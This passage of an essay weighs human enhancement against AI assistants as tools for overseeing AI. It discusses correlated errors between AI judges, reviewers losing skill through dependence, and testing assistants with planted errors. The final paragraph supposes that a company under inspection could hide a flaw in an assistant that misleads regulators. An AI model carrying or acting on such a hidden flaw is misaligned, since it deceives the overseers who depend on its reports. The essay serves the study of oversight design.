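| Reversibility | A drug wears off; a genetic change lasts for life | A company can switch an assistant off |
| Concentration of power | With the enhanced, or whoever controls access | With whoever builds the assistants |

Ordinary overseers can get better help much sooner than they could be enhanced, and a company can also find out sooner whether the help works. It can test an AI assistant this month by having people use it to look for planted errors, then withdraw it if they do worse and try another design. Testing and revising embryo selection in a similar way would take a generation.

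The strongest argument for enhancement is that it could reduce overseers' dependence on AI. Shi and colleagues measured how much different judges' mistakes overlapped, on a scale where 1 means they got exactly the same questions wrong. Two AI models from different companies scored 0.60, while people and a model scored about 0.41. An assistant from a rival company therefore offers less protection than it might seem to, because it will often miss what the AI it is checking missed. Enhanced people would presumably keep more of this human independence from AI errors if they didn't rely on assistants too, but they probably would, since even a very able person can't read a billion decisions.

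A decision to use AI help may also become harder to reverse over time, even though the assistant can be switched off. If reviewers spend five years approving its suggestions, they may forget how to do the work without it, and new staff may never learn. Regular sessions without help would maintain the skill and show how much of it remained. Parents can't undo their choice of embryo, but the selection companies now offer only picks a child the couple could have had anyway. Irreversibility is a much more serious objection to the large genetic changes the proposal would need.

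Both routes could put too much power in a few hands. A commenter on *New cause area* warns that the people who develop enhancement will not control its use, because voters will decide that in democracies and a handful of rulers will decide it elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen wants wide access to the technology, and wants a liberal democracy to have it first. AI help is easier to share, since a regulator, a newspaper or a rival company can run the same assistant for the price of the computing. But a hidden flaw in a popular assistant would mislead all of those users at once, and if the company under inspection had built the assistant, it would have the means and a motive to put one there. Regulators should therefore choose their own assistants and test them with deliberately planted errors.
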